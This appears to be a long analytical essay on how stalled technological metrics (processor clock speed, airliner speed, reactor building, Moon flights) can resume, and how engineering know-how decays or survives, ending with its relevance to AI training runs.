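Intel's and AMD's fastest current desktop chips both reach 5.7 GHz, according to Wccftech's *Rumor Claims Intel Coyote Cove P-Cores For Nova Lake CPUs Have Higher*. AMD has been at that level since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* (December 2026). A new AMD gaming chip for 2026 reaches 5.6 GHz, according to TweakTown's *AMD Ryzen 7 9850X3D announced, the world's fastest gaming CPU levels up* (2026). The highest clock speed of any production chip is 6.2 GHz, reached by an older Intel model, the Core i9-14900KS, according to Računalniške novice. Intel's clock speeds fell in the next generation.

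Processor clock speed rose from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to 5.7 GHz in 2026, an increase of 50%, or 1.9% a year. This is strictly speaking a resumption, but the whole gain equals about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate, so clock speed is more than twenty years behind its old trend. Even the 1.9% figure overstates the growth, because 3.8 GHz was the Pentium 4's normal speed, while today's figures are "boost" speeds. A chip reaches these when it has power and cooling to spare, often with only some of its cores busy.

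Overclockers, who run chips faster than the manufacturer specifies, have shown that much higher speeds are possible. On 15 May 2026 a Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx ran an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9.206 GHz, the current record on HWBOT (2026), a site that verifies such results. KitGuru reports that the chip can use up to 253 watts and normally reaches at most 6.0 GHz. The record was 53% above that speed.

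heise online's *Record clock speed* describes what the extra speed took. The team cooled the chip with liquid helium, which boils at −269°C. They used a specially selected specimen, and overclockers sometimes test hundreds of chips to find one good enough. Only one core had to reach the record speed, and only briefly. All this beat the previous record by less than 1%. No computer maker could sell such a machine for everyday use, just as airlines can't profitably fly passengers at every speed an aircraft can reach.

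The record also provides a rough test for stored capacity. If much unused clock speed had built up behind the heat limit, extreme cooling should release more of it now than it did twenty years ago. CDRinfo reported that hobbyists were already running Pentium 4 chips at 6 GHz in 2004, 58% above the fastest speed Intel sold. The margin in 2026 was about the same. Two things weaken the comparison. Somebody may have gone faster than 6 GHz in 2004, and overclockers have to use chips designed with long stages and moderate clocks. A processor designed for helium cooling might run a good deal faster than 9.2 GHz.

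### What would let clock speed grow again

If a manufacturer raised the voltage of a 5.7 GHz chip to reach the 10 GHz that Intel once promised, the cores would need (10 / 5.7)³, or about 5.4, times as much power by the cube rule. Better cooling would help because it removes heat and also reduces leakage, as Borkar noted. But the gain would be limited, and buyers would have to pay for the equipment and the electricity.

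Clock speed can keep growing for years only if each switching operation uses less energy. To double the frequency at the same power and capacitance, engineers would have to cut the voltage by 29% and still make the transistors switch twice as fast, but ordinary transistors slow down at lower voltage. Chip makers would probably need a different kind of switch, one that turns off sharply enough to work at a low threshold voltage without leaking.

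The industry has ended a plateau this way before. Gelsinger recounts that the clock speeds of Intel's leading processors flattened out in the mid-1980s, until the company changed from nMOS transistor circuits to CMOS. An nMOS circuit can draw current even when nothing is switching, while a CMOS circuit draws very little between switches. After the change, clock speed almost doubled every two years, or about 40% a year, faster than the average for 1979 to 2004.

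Chip watchers now expect far smaller improvements. According to TechPowerUp, one leaker says AMD's next desktop processors will pass 6 GHz, while another denies it. At the pre-2004 rate, a rise from 5.7 to 6 GHz would have taken a little over two months.

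## Cost, law and demand: airliner speed

Airlines carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, whereas nobody has ever sold a 10 GHz processor. A company that wanted to bring back supersonic travel would therefore already know it was possible, yet no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003.

Engineers usually give an aircraft's speed as a *Mach number*, its speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. At an airliner's cruising altitude, Mach 1 is about 660 mph. The table shows typical cruise speeds, which vary somewhat with load and route.

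| Aircraft | Entered service | Mach number | Approximate mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Havilland Comet 1 | 1952 | 0.70 | 460 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 0.82 | 540 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 0.84 | 550 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2.0 | 1,350 |
| Airbus A320 | 1988 | 0.78 | 510 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 0.85 | 560 |

Cruise speed rose about 17% in the six years between the Comet and the 707. Apart from Concorde, it has risen only about 4% since then, and the A320, one of the world's most common airliners, is slower than the 707.

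### Concorde's 27 years

Concorde cut the flight time between New York and London in half, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Between the Comet and the 747, cruise speed had grown by about 5 mph a year. At that pace, adding Concorde's extra 800 mph would have taken 160 years, so by AI Impacts' method Concorde was a discontinuity of more than 150 years. The gain in speed was lost when that one type of aircraft retired.

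Britain and France built only 20 Concordes, including prototypes. Fourteen entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. Other airlines took options on dozens more in the 1960s but dropped them all. British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in 2003, after a fatal crash near Paris in 2000, weak demand following the attacks of September 2001, and rising maintenance costs.

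### Why drag rises near the speed of sound

An aircraft pushes on the air in front of it, causing pressure changes that spread outward at the speed of sound. When the aircraft is flying slowly, these changes travel well ahead of it, so the air begins to move aside before it arrives. As the aircraft approaches Mach 1, the air moves aside less before it arrives.

An airliner meets extra drag below Mach 1 because air speeds up as it flows over the curved top of a wing, and some of it reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. The flight speed at which this first happens is the wing's *critical Mach number*. Slightly above it, a pocket of supersonic air forms over the wing and ends in a *shock wave*, a very thin layer where the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. The shock turns some of the air's kinetic energy into heat, which adds drag that the engines have to overcome. The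 pressure jump can also make the air behind the shock break away from the wing, which adds more drag.

A common approximation for the extra drag just above the critical Mach number is

C ≈ 20 × (M − M꜀)⁴

where M is the flight speed, M꜀ is the critical Mach number, and C is the addition to the drag coefficient, a measure of drag that allows for air density, speed and wing size. Suppose a wing has a critical Mach number of 0.78 and the aircraft's drag coefficient is otherwise 0.025. At Mach 0.85, shocks add about 0.0005, or 2%. At Mach 0.92 they add about 0.0077, or 31%. Doubling the distance beyond the critical Mach number multiplies the extra drag by 16, so airliners cruise just below the steep part of the curve.

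Better wing shapes have raised this point since the 1970s. Designers have mostly used the gain to build thicker and longer wings, which save weight and fuel at the same speed, rather than to fly faster.

### What Mach 2 does to fuel per seat

The drag coefficient peaks around Mach 1 and then falls, but it stays well above its subsonic level. In level flight, an aircraft's fuel use per mile is approximately

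fuel per mile = (weight × c) / (speed × L/D)

where c is the fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. Speed is in the denominator because a faster aircraft runs its engines for less time on each mile. These rounded figures compare Concorde with an early 747.

| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed (mph) | 1,350 | 550 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
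| Pounds of fuel per hour per pound of thrust | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Maximum takeoff weight per seat (tonnes) | 1.85 | 0.9 |

Concorde used about twice as much fuel per mile as the 747 for each tonne of aircraft. It also weighed about twice as much per seat, so it used roughly four times as much fuel per seat. Its tanks held about 96 tonnes of fuel, which was more than half of its maximum takeoff weight and nearly a tonne for each of its 100 seats, and a flight from London to New York used most of it.

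Fuel often makes up around a quarter of an airline's costs, so using four times as much fuel per seat raises the cost of a seat by 75%, even before counting the more expensive aircraft. Some passengers will pay that much more to save three or four hours, but most won't.

### The Sonic Cruiser

In 2001 Boeing proposed a much smaller increase in speed. Its Sonic Cruiser would have carried 200 to 250 passengers at Mach 0.95 to 0.98, about 15% faster than other long-range airliners. It would have stayed below the speed of sound, so it would have caused no sonic boom and needed no change in the law.

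Boeing dropped the project in December 2002 because airlines preferred lower costs. It used much of the planned technology, including lightweight composites and more efficient engines, in a conventional aircraft that became the 787. Boeing advertised the 787 as using about 20% less fuel than the older 767 at an ordinary cruise speed.

Airlines had the same kind of choice as car makers, and they chose lower fuel use over speed. The timing probably mattered, since many airlines were in financial trouble after September 2001. But no manufacturer has offered a Mach 0.95 airliner in the more than twenty years since then.

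### How the sonic boom led to a ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves along its length. These merge on their way to the ground into two sharp pressure changes, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a *sonic boom*. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic. By a common rule of thumb, it covers a strip about one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. A Concorde crossing the United States at 50,000 feet would have exposed about 125,000 square miles to the noise.

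The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of sonic booms in 1964 by having military aircraft make 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes the test as a major catalyst in ending plans for supersonic flight over the United States. Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, the 2707, in 1971.

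The FAA banned civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States in 1973. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency's proposal to lift the ban, explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that regulators had no good way to monitor or control booms. The agency therefore limited speed in order to prevent noise. In 1978 it extended the restrictions to aircraft approaching from the sea, because Concorde's booms were reaching the coast from offshore. Many other countries also restricted supersonic flight over land.

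### Removing one constraint at a time

Military aircraft show that physics does not prevent faster flight. The SR-71 spy plane flew at more than Mach 3 in the 1960s, and the F-22 fighter can cruise supersonically without afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the engine's exhaust. But even air forces have stopped trying to raise top speed. The F-15 of the 1970s can reach about Mach 2.5, while the newer F-35 is limited to about Mach 1.6.

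The US ban never applied to flights over the open ocean, so ocean routes offer a comparison for judging its effect on demand. Airlines could have flown supersonic aircraft across the Atlantic and Pacific at any time in the last fifty years, but only British Airways and Air France did so regularly. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect, though they knew the FAA had proposed one. In 2021, with the ban still in force, the American start-up Boom Supersonic claimed in *United Adding Supersonic Speeds with New Agreement to Buy Aircraft* that its planned airliner could connect more than 500 destinations. If so, the ban left a large market open.

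The ban did shrink that market, which matters because a manufacturer has to spread billions of dollars of development costs over the aircraft it sells. Repealing the ban could make a supersonic airliner profitable if it is already close, but not if its costs are far too high.

A quiet aircraft would remove the main reason for the ban, but it would still burn more fuel. It would also have to be quiet near airports. Modern airliner engines save fuel and reduce noise by using a large fan to move a lot of air fairly slowly. Such a fan creates too much drag on a supersonic aircraft, which needs a narrower engine with a faster, louder jet. Five decades of work on subsonic engines have produced better materials and computer models that a supersonic engine can use. But the biggest improvement, the large fan, helps little, so this work has built up less latent capacity for speed than one might expect.

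If fuel were free, supersonic flights over the ocean would probably return, since the extra running cost would be much smaller. Strong enough demand would have the same effect, because passengers would pay for the fuel. But demand is hard to measure before an aircraft exists. Aerion, an American company developing a supersonic business jet, reported orders worth more than $11 billion and still shut down in 2021 because it could not raise the money to start production.

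Over the ocean, the binding constraint on supersonic flights is therefore most likely whether enough passengers will pay what they cost. Over land, the law prohibits these flights regardless of cost. A new aircraft also needs an engine that nobody has finished, which currently determines how soon flights could resume.

### Eighteen months after the order to repeal

On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), that described supersonic flight as "safe, sustainable, and commercially viable" and directed the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. In an interview for Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?*, Boom's chief executive, Blake Scholl, said it took just 115 days to get from a supersonic flight in February to "regulatory approval in June", but the order only started the process. The FAA announced its proposed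 rule on 30 June 2026, almost seven months after the deadline for repeal, and BNN Bloomberg reports that the agency hopes to finish the new standards by mid-2027.

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. An aircraft could fly faster than sound if the pressure of its boom at ground level did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, eighteen times the proposed limit.

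The FAA expects the first operators to meet this limit with a technique called *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air, so shock waves bend upward as they descend from cold air into warmer air. If the aircraft isn't too fast, the waves turn back before reaching the ground, and people there hear only a low rumble. NASA has demonstrated the technique, and Boom did so on 10 February 2025.

This only works within a narrow range of speeds. In still air, the aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at the ground. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature. In a standard atmosphere, that temperature is 288 kelvin at sea level and 217 kelvin at cruising altitude, so the upper limit is √(288/217), or about Mach 1.15, though wind can change it. That is about 760 mph, compared with 560 mph for a 787. Flying at that speed would save at most about 70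 minutes on a 2,500-mile flight across the United States. Lifting the ban in this form would not bring Mach 2 flights over land.

Faster flights over land would require a much quieter boom. NASA built its experimental X-59 to soften the boom to a "thump" (AIN, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). The aircraft's very long nose and carefully shaped body keep its shock waves from merging. It first flew in October 2025 and was making further test flights in March 2026. NASA plans several years of testing, including flights over communities to find out how much noise people will accept. The FAA proposal would still forbid a softened boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot, because the agency wants more research first. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, does not expect to complete a standard for low-boom aircraft until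 2031.

Manufacturers also need a rule on takeoff and landing noise, which the FAA will address in a separate proposal that the executive order requires by 6 December 2026. The FAA doesn't expect anyone to apply for approval of a new supersonic aircraft design until it has set those noise limits. In its cost estimates, the agency assumes that no operator will seek permission for supersonic flights in the first two years and that five will in the third.

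### Boom's airliner

Boom started work about a decade before the government moved to lift the ban. Its small test aircraft, XB-1, passed Mach 1 in January 2025. XB-1 used three existing military engines, so the flights tested its shape and controls but not the engine for an airliner.

The airliner, Overture, is supposed to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 and fly from New York to London in about three and a half hours, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). Even if it succeeds, top airliner speed would remain below its 1976 level, because Overture would be about 16% slower than Concorde. The lower speed is partly meant to let it do without the afterburners Concorde used for takeoff and for accelerating through Mach 1.

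Boom Supersonic has repeatedly delayed its Overture airliner. In 2017 it planned to introduce the aircraft in 2023, according to AeroXplorer's *Supersonic Travel is Back! Or is it Really?*. In 2021 it promised a finished aircraft in 2025, a first flight in 2026 and passengers by 2029, but it has not yet built an Overture. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, said in October 2026 that 2029 is "not going to happen". United has agreed to buy 15 Overtures if they meet its requirements, with options on 35 more.

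Boom's passenger service was supposedly six years away in 2017 and is still at least three years away in 2026, so the company has come about three years closer in nine years. At that pace, the first passengers would board around 2035. This extrapolation is crude, but it allows for delays that official schedules leave out.

The engine is a large part of the remaining work. Rolls-Royce stopped working with Boom in 2022, and that December Boom announced that it would develop its own engine, Symphony (Contrary Research, *Boom Supersonic*). On 21 November 2026, Boom fired a prototype of the engine's core, running the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine together for the first time (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Boom still has to test the core further, build the complete engine and get it certified.

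Yahoo! Finance's *United Airlines CEO Sets Boom Overture Odds At 50-50* reports that Kirby gives Boom an even chance of getting Overture to fly, while the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said it will never happen. Air France's chief executive is among those who argue that supersonic travel is too expensive and complex to grow large, according to Skift. Scholl replies that Concorde was a Cold War prestige project that never put profit first, and that Boom is designing Overture with airlines. Boom has better materials and design tools than Concorde's engineers had, but the basic fuel penalty of supersonic flight remains. Kirby's doubts carry extra weight because United is one of Boom's customers.

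Critics also object to the emissions. In 2018 the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, estimated that a new supersonic airliner would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as a subsonic one on the same route. In the best case, compared with business-class passengers only, it would burn three times as much. The group modelled a Mach 2.2 aircraft, so the slower Overture might do somewhat better. Boom and United say they will work to increase supplies of sustainable aviation fuel, which can come from waste or plants. This fuel could lower net emissions, but it costs more than ordinary jet fuel, and a supersonic aircraft would need several times as much per passenger as a subsonic one.

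Boom also needs far more money to finish the aircraft. It had raised $270 million by June 2021, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Wants to Bring Back Supersonic Air Travel*, and it raised another $300 million in December 2025, but a new airliner usually costs several billion dollars to develop. Boom now plans to earn some of this by selling gas turbines that use the same core as Symphony to generate electricity for AI data centres. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Boom aims to deliver the first in mid-2027 and to make 50 a year by 2029. Sales could pay for the airliner, and running the turbines will teach Boom's engineers about the core. But if the turbines sell well, Boom will have a more profitable use for the same engineers and factories than building a faster aircraft.

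## What is lost and what is gained during neglect

When a metric is neglected, know-how decays as people leave and skills go unused, while advances made for other purposes add to what engineers could do if they returned to it. For example, most of the engineers who designed Concorde in the 1960s had retired by the time Boom began work on a supersonic airliner, so Boom can't hire that experience, although it can buy better tools than they had.

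### A simple model of latent capacity

One equation can hold both processes:

Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − d) × Kₜ + s

K is latent capacity in year t, measured in the metric's own units. The decay rate d is the share of capacity lost each year, and s is the yearly gain from *spillovers*, the incidental advances from other work.

Suppose capacity is 100 on the day work stops and spillovers add 5 units a year. The table compares decay rates of 2% and 30%.

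| Years since work stopped | Capacity at 2% decay | Capacity at 30% decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 75 |
| 5 | 114 | 31 |
| 10 | 127 | 19 |
| 20 | 150 | 17 |

Capacity grows only while spillovers exceed losses. At 2% decay, it loses 2 units and gains 5 in the first year, and it keeps rising towards 250 (s divided by d). When decay is this slow, engineers who return after a longer stall have more capacity to use. At 30% decay, capacity soon settles near 17. Most of the loss from such fast decay happens in the first five years, so engineers who return after twenty years have about as much capacity as those who return after ten.

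Car engines belong near the slow end, because manufacturers never stopped designing and building them. Cases in which production itself slows or stops are harder.

### How fast firms forget

Economists call the loss of a firm's production experience *organisational forgetting*. The best-known estimate comes from Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), who studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. Earlier researchers had measured a yard's experience by the total number of ships it had built, a number that can never fall. Argote and her colleagues let experience fade:

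Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here q is the month's output and λ is the share of knowledge that a yard keeps from one month to the next. The estimate of λ is the value that best explained how much each yard produced with its workers and equipment. The physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives the result as a loss of 15% to 25% of knowledge a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3% and 14% of its knowledge after a year.

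C. Lanier Benkard (2000) found slower but still substantial forgetting in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Deliveries fell from about 40 in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978. When production picked up again, each aircraft took more labour than before the slump, the opposite of what a learning curve predicts. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience each year. Experience with the original aircraft carried over only partly to a shorter version introduced in the late 1970s.

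Later researchers found much less forgetting in both industries. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson rebuilt the shipyard data from records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. The new estimates were far smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, which is still 31% to 52% a year. Thompson's earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), had shown that estimates of the yards' learning changed once the data included their investment in equipment, and that some of their productivity gains came from letting quality fall. If new machinery accounted for part of the apparent learning, the yards had less experience to forget.

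For aircraft, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski pointed to simpler reasons than organisational forgetting for rising costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner in the 1980s as economists at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that the three compared costs before and after strikes on the MD-80 and L-1011 production lines. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Airlines with grounded aircraft also sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. A model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft closely matched the MD-80's costs without any organisational forgetting.

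These critics had richer data, so the estimate that a shipyard loses nearly everything in a year is probably much too high. But a strike is weak evidence about a long stall, because it is short and because supervisors and managers at both companies kept working through it.

The rate of forgetting also seems to vary with the work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* covers seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and finds virtually no loss of knowledge. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) finds forgetting at ambulance companies, with a sizable part due to individual workers' skills decaying rather than staff leaving. One plausible explanation is that an engineering firm keeps much of its experience in drawings and calculations, while a paramedic's skill depends on practice.

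No single decay rate can describe a stall of several decades. Even a loss of 3% a month would leave a firm with less than a thousandth of its knowledge after twenty years, yet its drawings, published science and surviving products would still exist. A better model would divide knowledge into a part that fades within a few years and a part that barely fades. How quickly engineers can restart then depends on how much they need from the part that fades.

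### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons depend on it, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

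Some of the evidence comes from the wartime project to build the first atomic bomb. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 18 senior scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, shape plutonium and fire many detonators at almost the same instant, and they could not derive these skills from the physics.

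MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. According to MacKenzie, who reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines*, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on personal judgement about which results to trust. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's measured energy came within 25% of it. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s, one interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States. Another tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

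The sociologists' third argument is that countries found the bomb hard to copy. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they note that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. But much of the work was producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so we can't tell from the delay how much a lack of skill slowed them.

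The interviews also have an obvious weakness, since designers who want to keep their laboratories open have a reason to stress that nobody could replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a later team would have the great advantage of knowing that the bomb works, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find simpler routes to a crude weapon.

The American weapons programme provides firmer evidence of loss. In the 2000s the government needed more of a classified material code-named Fogbank to refurbish warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how they made it in the 1980s and that almost all the experts had left. Relearning the process contributed to a delay of at least a year, though a well-funded team recovered from the loss in years rather than decades.

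### Building reactors after decades with few orders

American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, though they later finished some they had already started. The two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia therefore show what happens when an industry restarts after about thirty years.

Construction of the two Vogtle reactors began in 2009. The owners expected to spend $14 billion and to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to CleanTechnica's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 Begins Commercial Operation* (2024). The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, seven years late, and took roughly twice as long to build as planned. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution puts the final cost at around $35 billion, two and a half times the original estimate. The exact total is uncertain because several owners financed the project separately and the original builder, Westinghouse,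 went bankrupt. Estimates at state hearings ranged from $32 billion to $35 billion or more, according to S&P Global (2024).

The Department of Energy blames the Vogtle nuclear plant's problems on an incomplete design, an immature supply chain and an untrained workforce, according to Canary Media's *To meet US nuclear goals, big reactors need to get built today*. The supply chain and the workforce had decayed while few utilities were building reactors. The incomplete design was a separate problem, since Vogtle was the first American plant to use the AP1000, a new reactor model.

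A comparison with China helps separate the two. China was building many reactors when it started its first AP1000, at Sanmen, also in 2009, yet that reactor entered service almost five years late, in 2018. The design's novelty therefore probably explains a large part of Vogtle's seven-year delay as well. The comparison is loose, because China and the United States differ in wages, regulation and much else.

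Costs had also been rising long before the American industry largely stopped building reactors. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, but Heninger of AI Impacts writes that growing safety regulation then reversed the trend. He adds that nuclear power supporters who want lighter regulation hope to return to 1960s costs, about a tenth of today's, but don't expect to reach the far lower costs that the 1960s trend would have produced by now.

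Some of the lost skill came back quickly. The Department of Energy estimates that Vogtle's second new reactor cost about 20% less to build than the first, and that the project trained more than 30,000 workers. Jigar Shah, who ran the department's loan office, put the saving at 30%. The department was promoting new reactors when it published these figures, but a saving of this kind is plausible because crews could apply their experience from the first unit directly to the second.

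*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025) forecasts further savings if builders keep to a standard design and pass lessons from one project to the next. But when Vogtle's last reactor opened in 2024, the U.S. Energy Information Administration counted no other reactors under construction in the United States, so the newly trained workers had no similar plant to move to.

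### Returning to the Moon

No astronauts flew to the Moon between December 1972 and 1 April 2026, when NASA launched four people on Artemis II. They flew around the Moon without landing and returned safely on 10 April. They travelled about 4,000 miles farther from Earth than the Apollo 13 crew had in 1970, a gain of less than 2% in 56 years.

NASA's second effort to send people to the Moon has taken much longer than its first. In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, and Apollo astronauts orbited the Moon seven and a half years later. In 2006, NASA chose Lockheed Martin to build the Orion capsule, which carried the Artemis II crew almost twenty years later. The Artemis program has not yet landed anyone. Under the plan NASA announced in February 2026, Artemis III will practise docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and Artemis IV will attempt the first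 landing in 2028 at the earliest.

Money explains much of the difference. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending at its peak in the 1960s and now receives less than half of 1%. Politicians also changed the goal, most notably when President Obama cancelled the earlier Constellation programme in 2010. Effort never returned to anything near its Apollo level, so the slow restart is weak evidence of how quickly NASA could have rebuilt its old abilities with Apollo's budget.

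NASA still had the documents for the F-1, the main engine of the Apollo rocket, but the drawings didn't show many small adjustments that the original builders had made by hand. Lee Hutchinson described in Ars Technica (2013) how a young NASA team took an F-1 apart, scanned the parts, rebuilt some of them and test-fired one section of the engine. Even so, NASA did not put the F-1 back into production. Its new rocket uses main engines left over from the Space Shuttle, which had kept that technology in use until 2011.

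Orion's heat shield uses a version of Avcoat, the material that protected Apollo capsules. To save labour, engineers attached it in blocks instead of filling hundreds of thousands of small cells by hand. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, pieces of the charred surface broke away because gas could not escape from the material fast enough. The investigation helped delay Artemis II, and NASA changed the crew's re-entry path as a precaution. Engineers could not tell from Avcoat's earlier success how a new version would behave under different conditions.

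Other industries contributed a good deal in the meantime. The landers come from SpaceX and Blue Origin, and SpaceX developed its rockets largely by launching satellites. But the equation at the start adds such gains to the remaining know-how, as though one could replace the other. Building a spacecraft takes both an engine and a team that can integrate it. When a project needs both technology and know-how, the scarcer one limits how fast it can restart.

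### What keeps know-how alive

Know-how seems to survive best when people keep making something similar. This keeps suppliers in business and lets new workers learn from experienced ones. It may be why car makers could return to engine power so easily, while the builders at Vogtle had to train a workforce first. But the similarity has to be close. American shipyards kept building reactors for navy submarines throughout the civilian pause, but that did not prepare construction firms to build a large power station.

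Documents help most when they record how people did the work as well as what they made. The F-1 drawings showed the engine's shape but left out many of the adjustments. Secrecy makes good records harder to keep, because fewer people can read and correct them. New employees at Los Alamos can learn how nuclear weapons work only after they receive security clearance, so the laboratory has to teach them itself (Gibson, 2026, *Transforming learning*). It also needs experienced teachers. In 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, told Slate that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*).

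People who move between projects can carry knowledge that documents leave out. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that shipyards that started later were more productive at the outset than the early ones had been, which suggests that they benefited from others' experience. Once production was under way, though, the yards seemed to learn little from one another. Britain's atomic bomb programme could draw on several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos but still took longer than the Manhattan Project, perhaps partly because it had far less money.

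Inputs such as engines and chips are the easiest to keep improving, provided they have other buyers. Jet engines improved this way before they went into record-breaking cars, since car racers made up almost none of the market. But a supplier whose only customer stops ordering has no reason to improve its product and may close. The builders of the Vogtle nuclear plant ran into this problem when they looked for companies that could make reactor parts.

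### How much of this applies to AI training

Large training runs also depend on judgement that is hard to write down. In 2022 Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta published *OPT*, a paper on a language model they had trained on 992 chips, along with a logbook of the run. In two months they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines because of hardware failures. When the model's errors suddenly began to grow, the team resumed training from an earlier saved copy and made smaller adjustments at each training step, often without knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

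Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on about 16,000 chips that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the rest. Meta had turned part of its engineers' experience into code, which remains when they leave, although somebody has to adapt it to each new generation of chips.

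OpenAI staff gave a similar account in a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025. That model had occupied hundreds of people, but Alex Paino, one of the leaders of the run, estimated that five to ten people could now retrain the earlier GPT-4. During the GPT-4.5 run, staff spent weeks on what looked like several separate faults before tracing them to one rare bug in basic software for adding numbers. Repeating an old run therefore seems to become easy quickly, but a run larger than any before it can expose new problems. Both accounts come from the companies that did the work, and companies have less reason to publish runs they abandoned.

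AI developers meet most of the conditions for slow decay as long as they are only moving effort from one scaling dimension to another. A laboratory that shifts spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning still runs large clusters of chips, with much of the same software and many of the same engineers. It can also keep its old code, data and trained models unchanged, whereas a shipyard could not store its workers' skills this way. Researchers also move between laboratories and take unpublished knowledge with them. The judgement needed to plan a record-sized run may fade if a company goes several years without attempting one, but new staff could practise on smaller runs, which cost far less than a practice reactor.

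Chips keep improving during such a shift, because developers need them for every kind of training and for running finished models. A halt to all advanced AI work would give chipmakers less reason to improve their chips for AI. Heninger points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors, the chips that most developers use, and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. During a halt, gamers and scientists would still buy graphics processors.

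## How often stalled metrics have jumped back

Several researchers have searched large collections of historical data for stalls and jumps. Wide surveys like these are needed to find out how often metrics recover, though case studies can explain why one metric recovered and another didn't.

### Long stalls are common

AI Impacts' 2023 list of stalls covers eleven series, including the fuel efficiency of farm tractors, the longest bridge span and the brightest artificial light. Heninger divided them into 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The plateaus lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21, so a stall of ten or twenty years is not unusual. The periods of progress were about as long on average.

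Heninger picked out the plateaus by eye, so someone else might count them differently. The average plateau length is also probably too low, because some plateaus hadn't ended when the data did. The tractor series, for example, stops in 1970, thirty years into its plateau. The longest plateau, in the greatest distance anyone had travelled from Earth, ended without a jump, because Artemis II went only slightly farther than Apollo 13.

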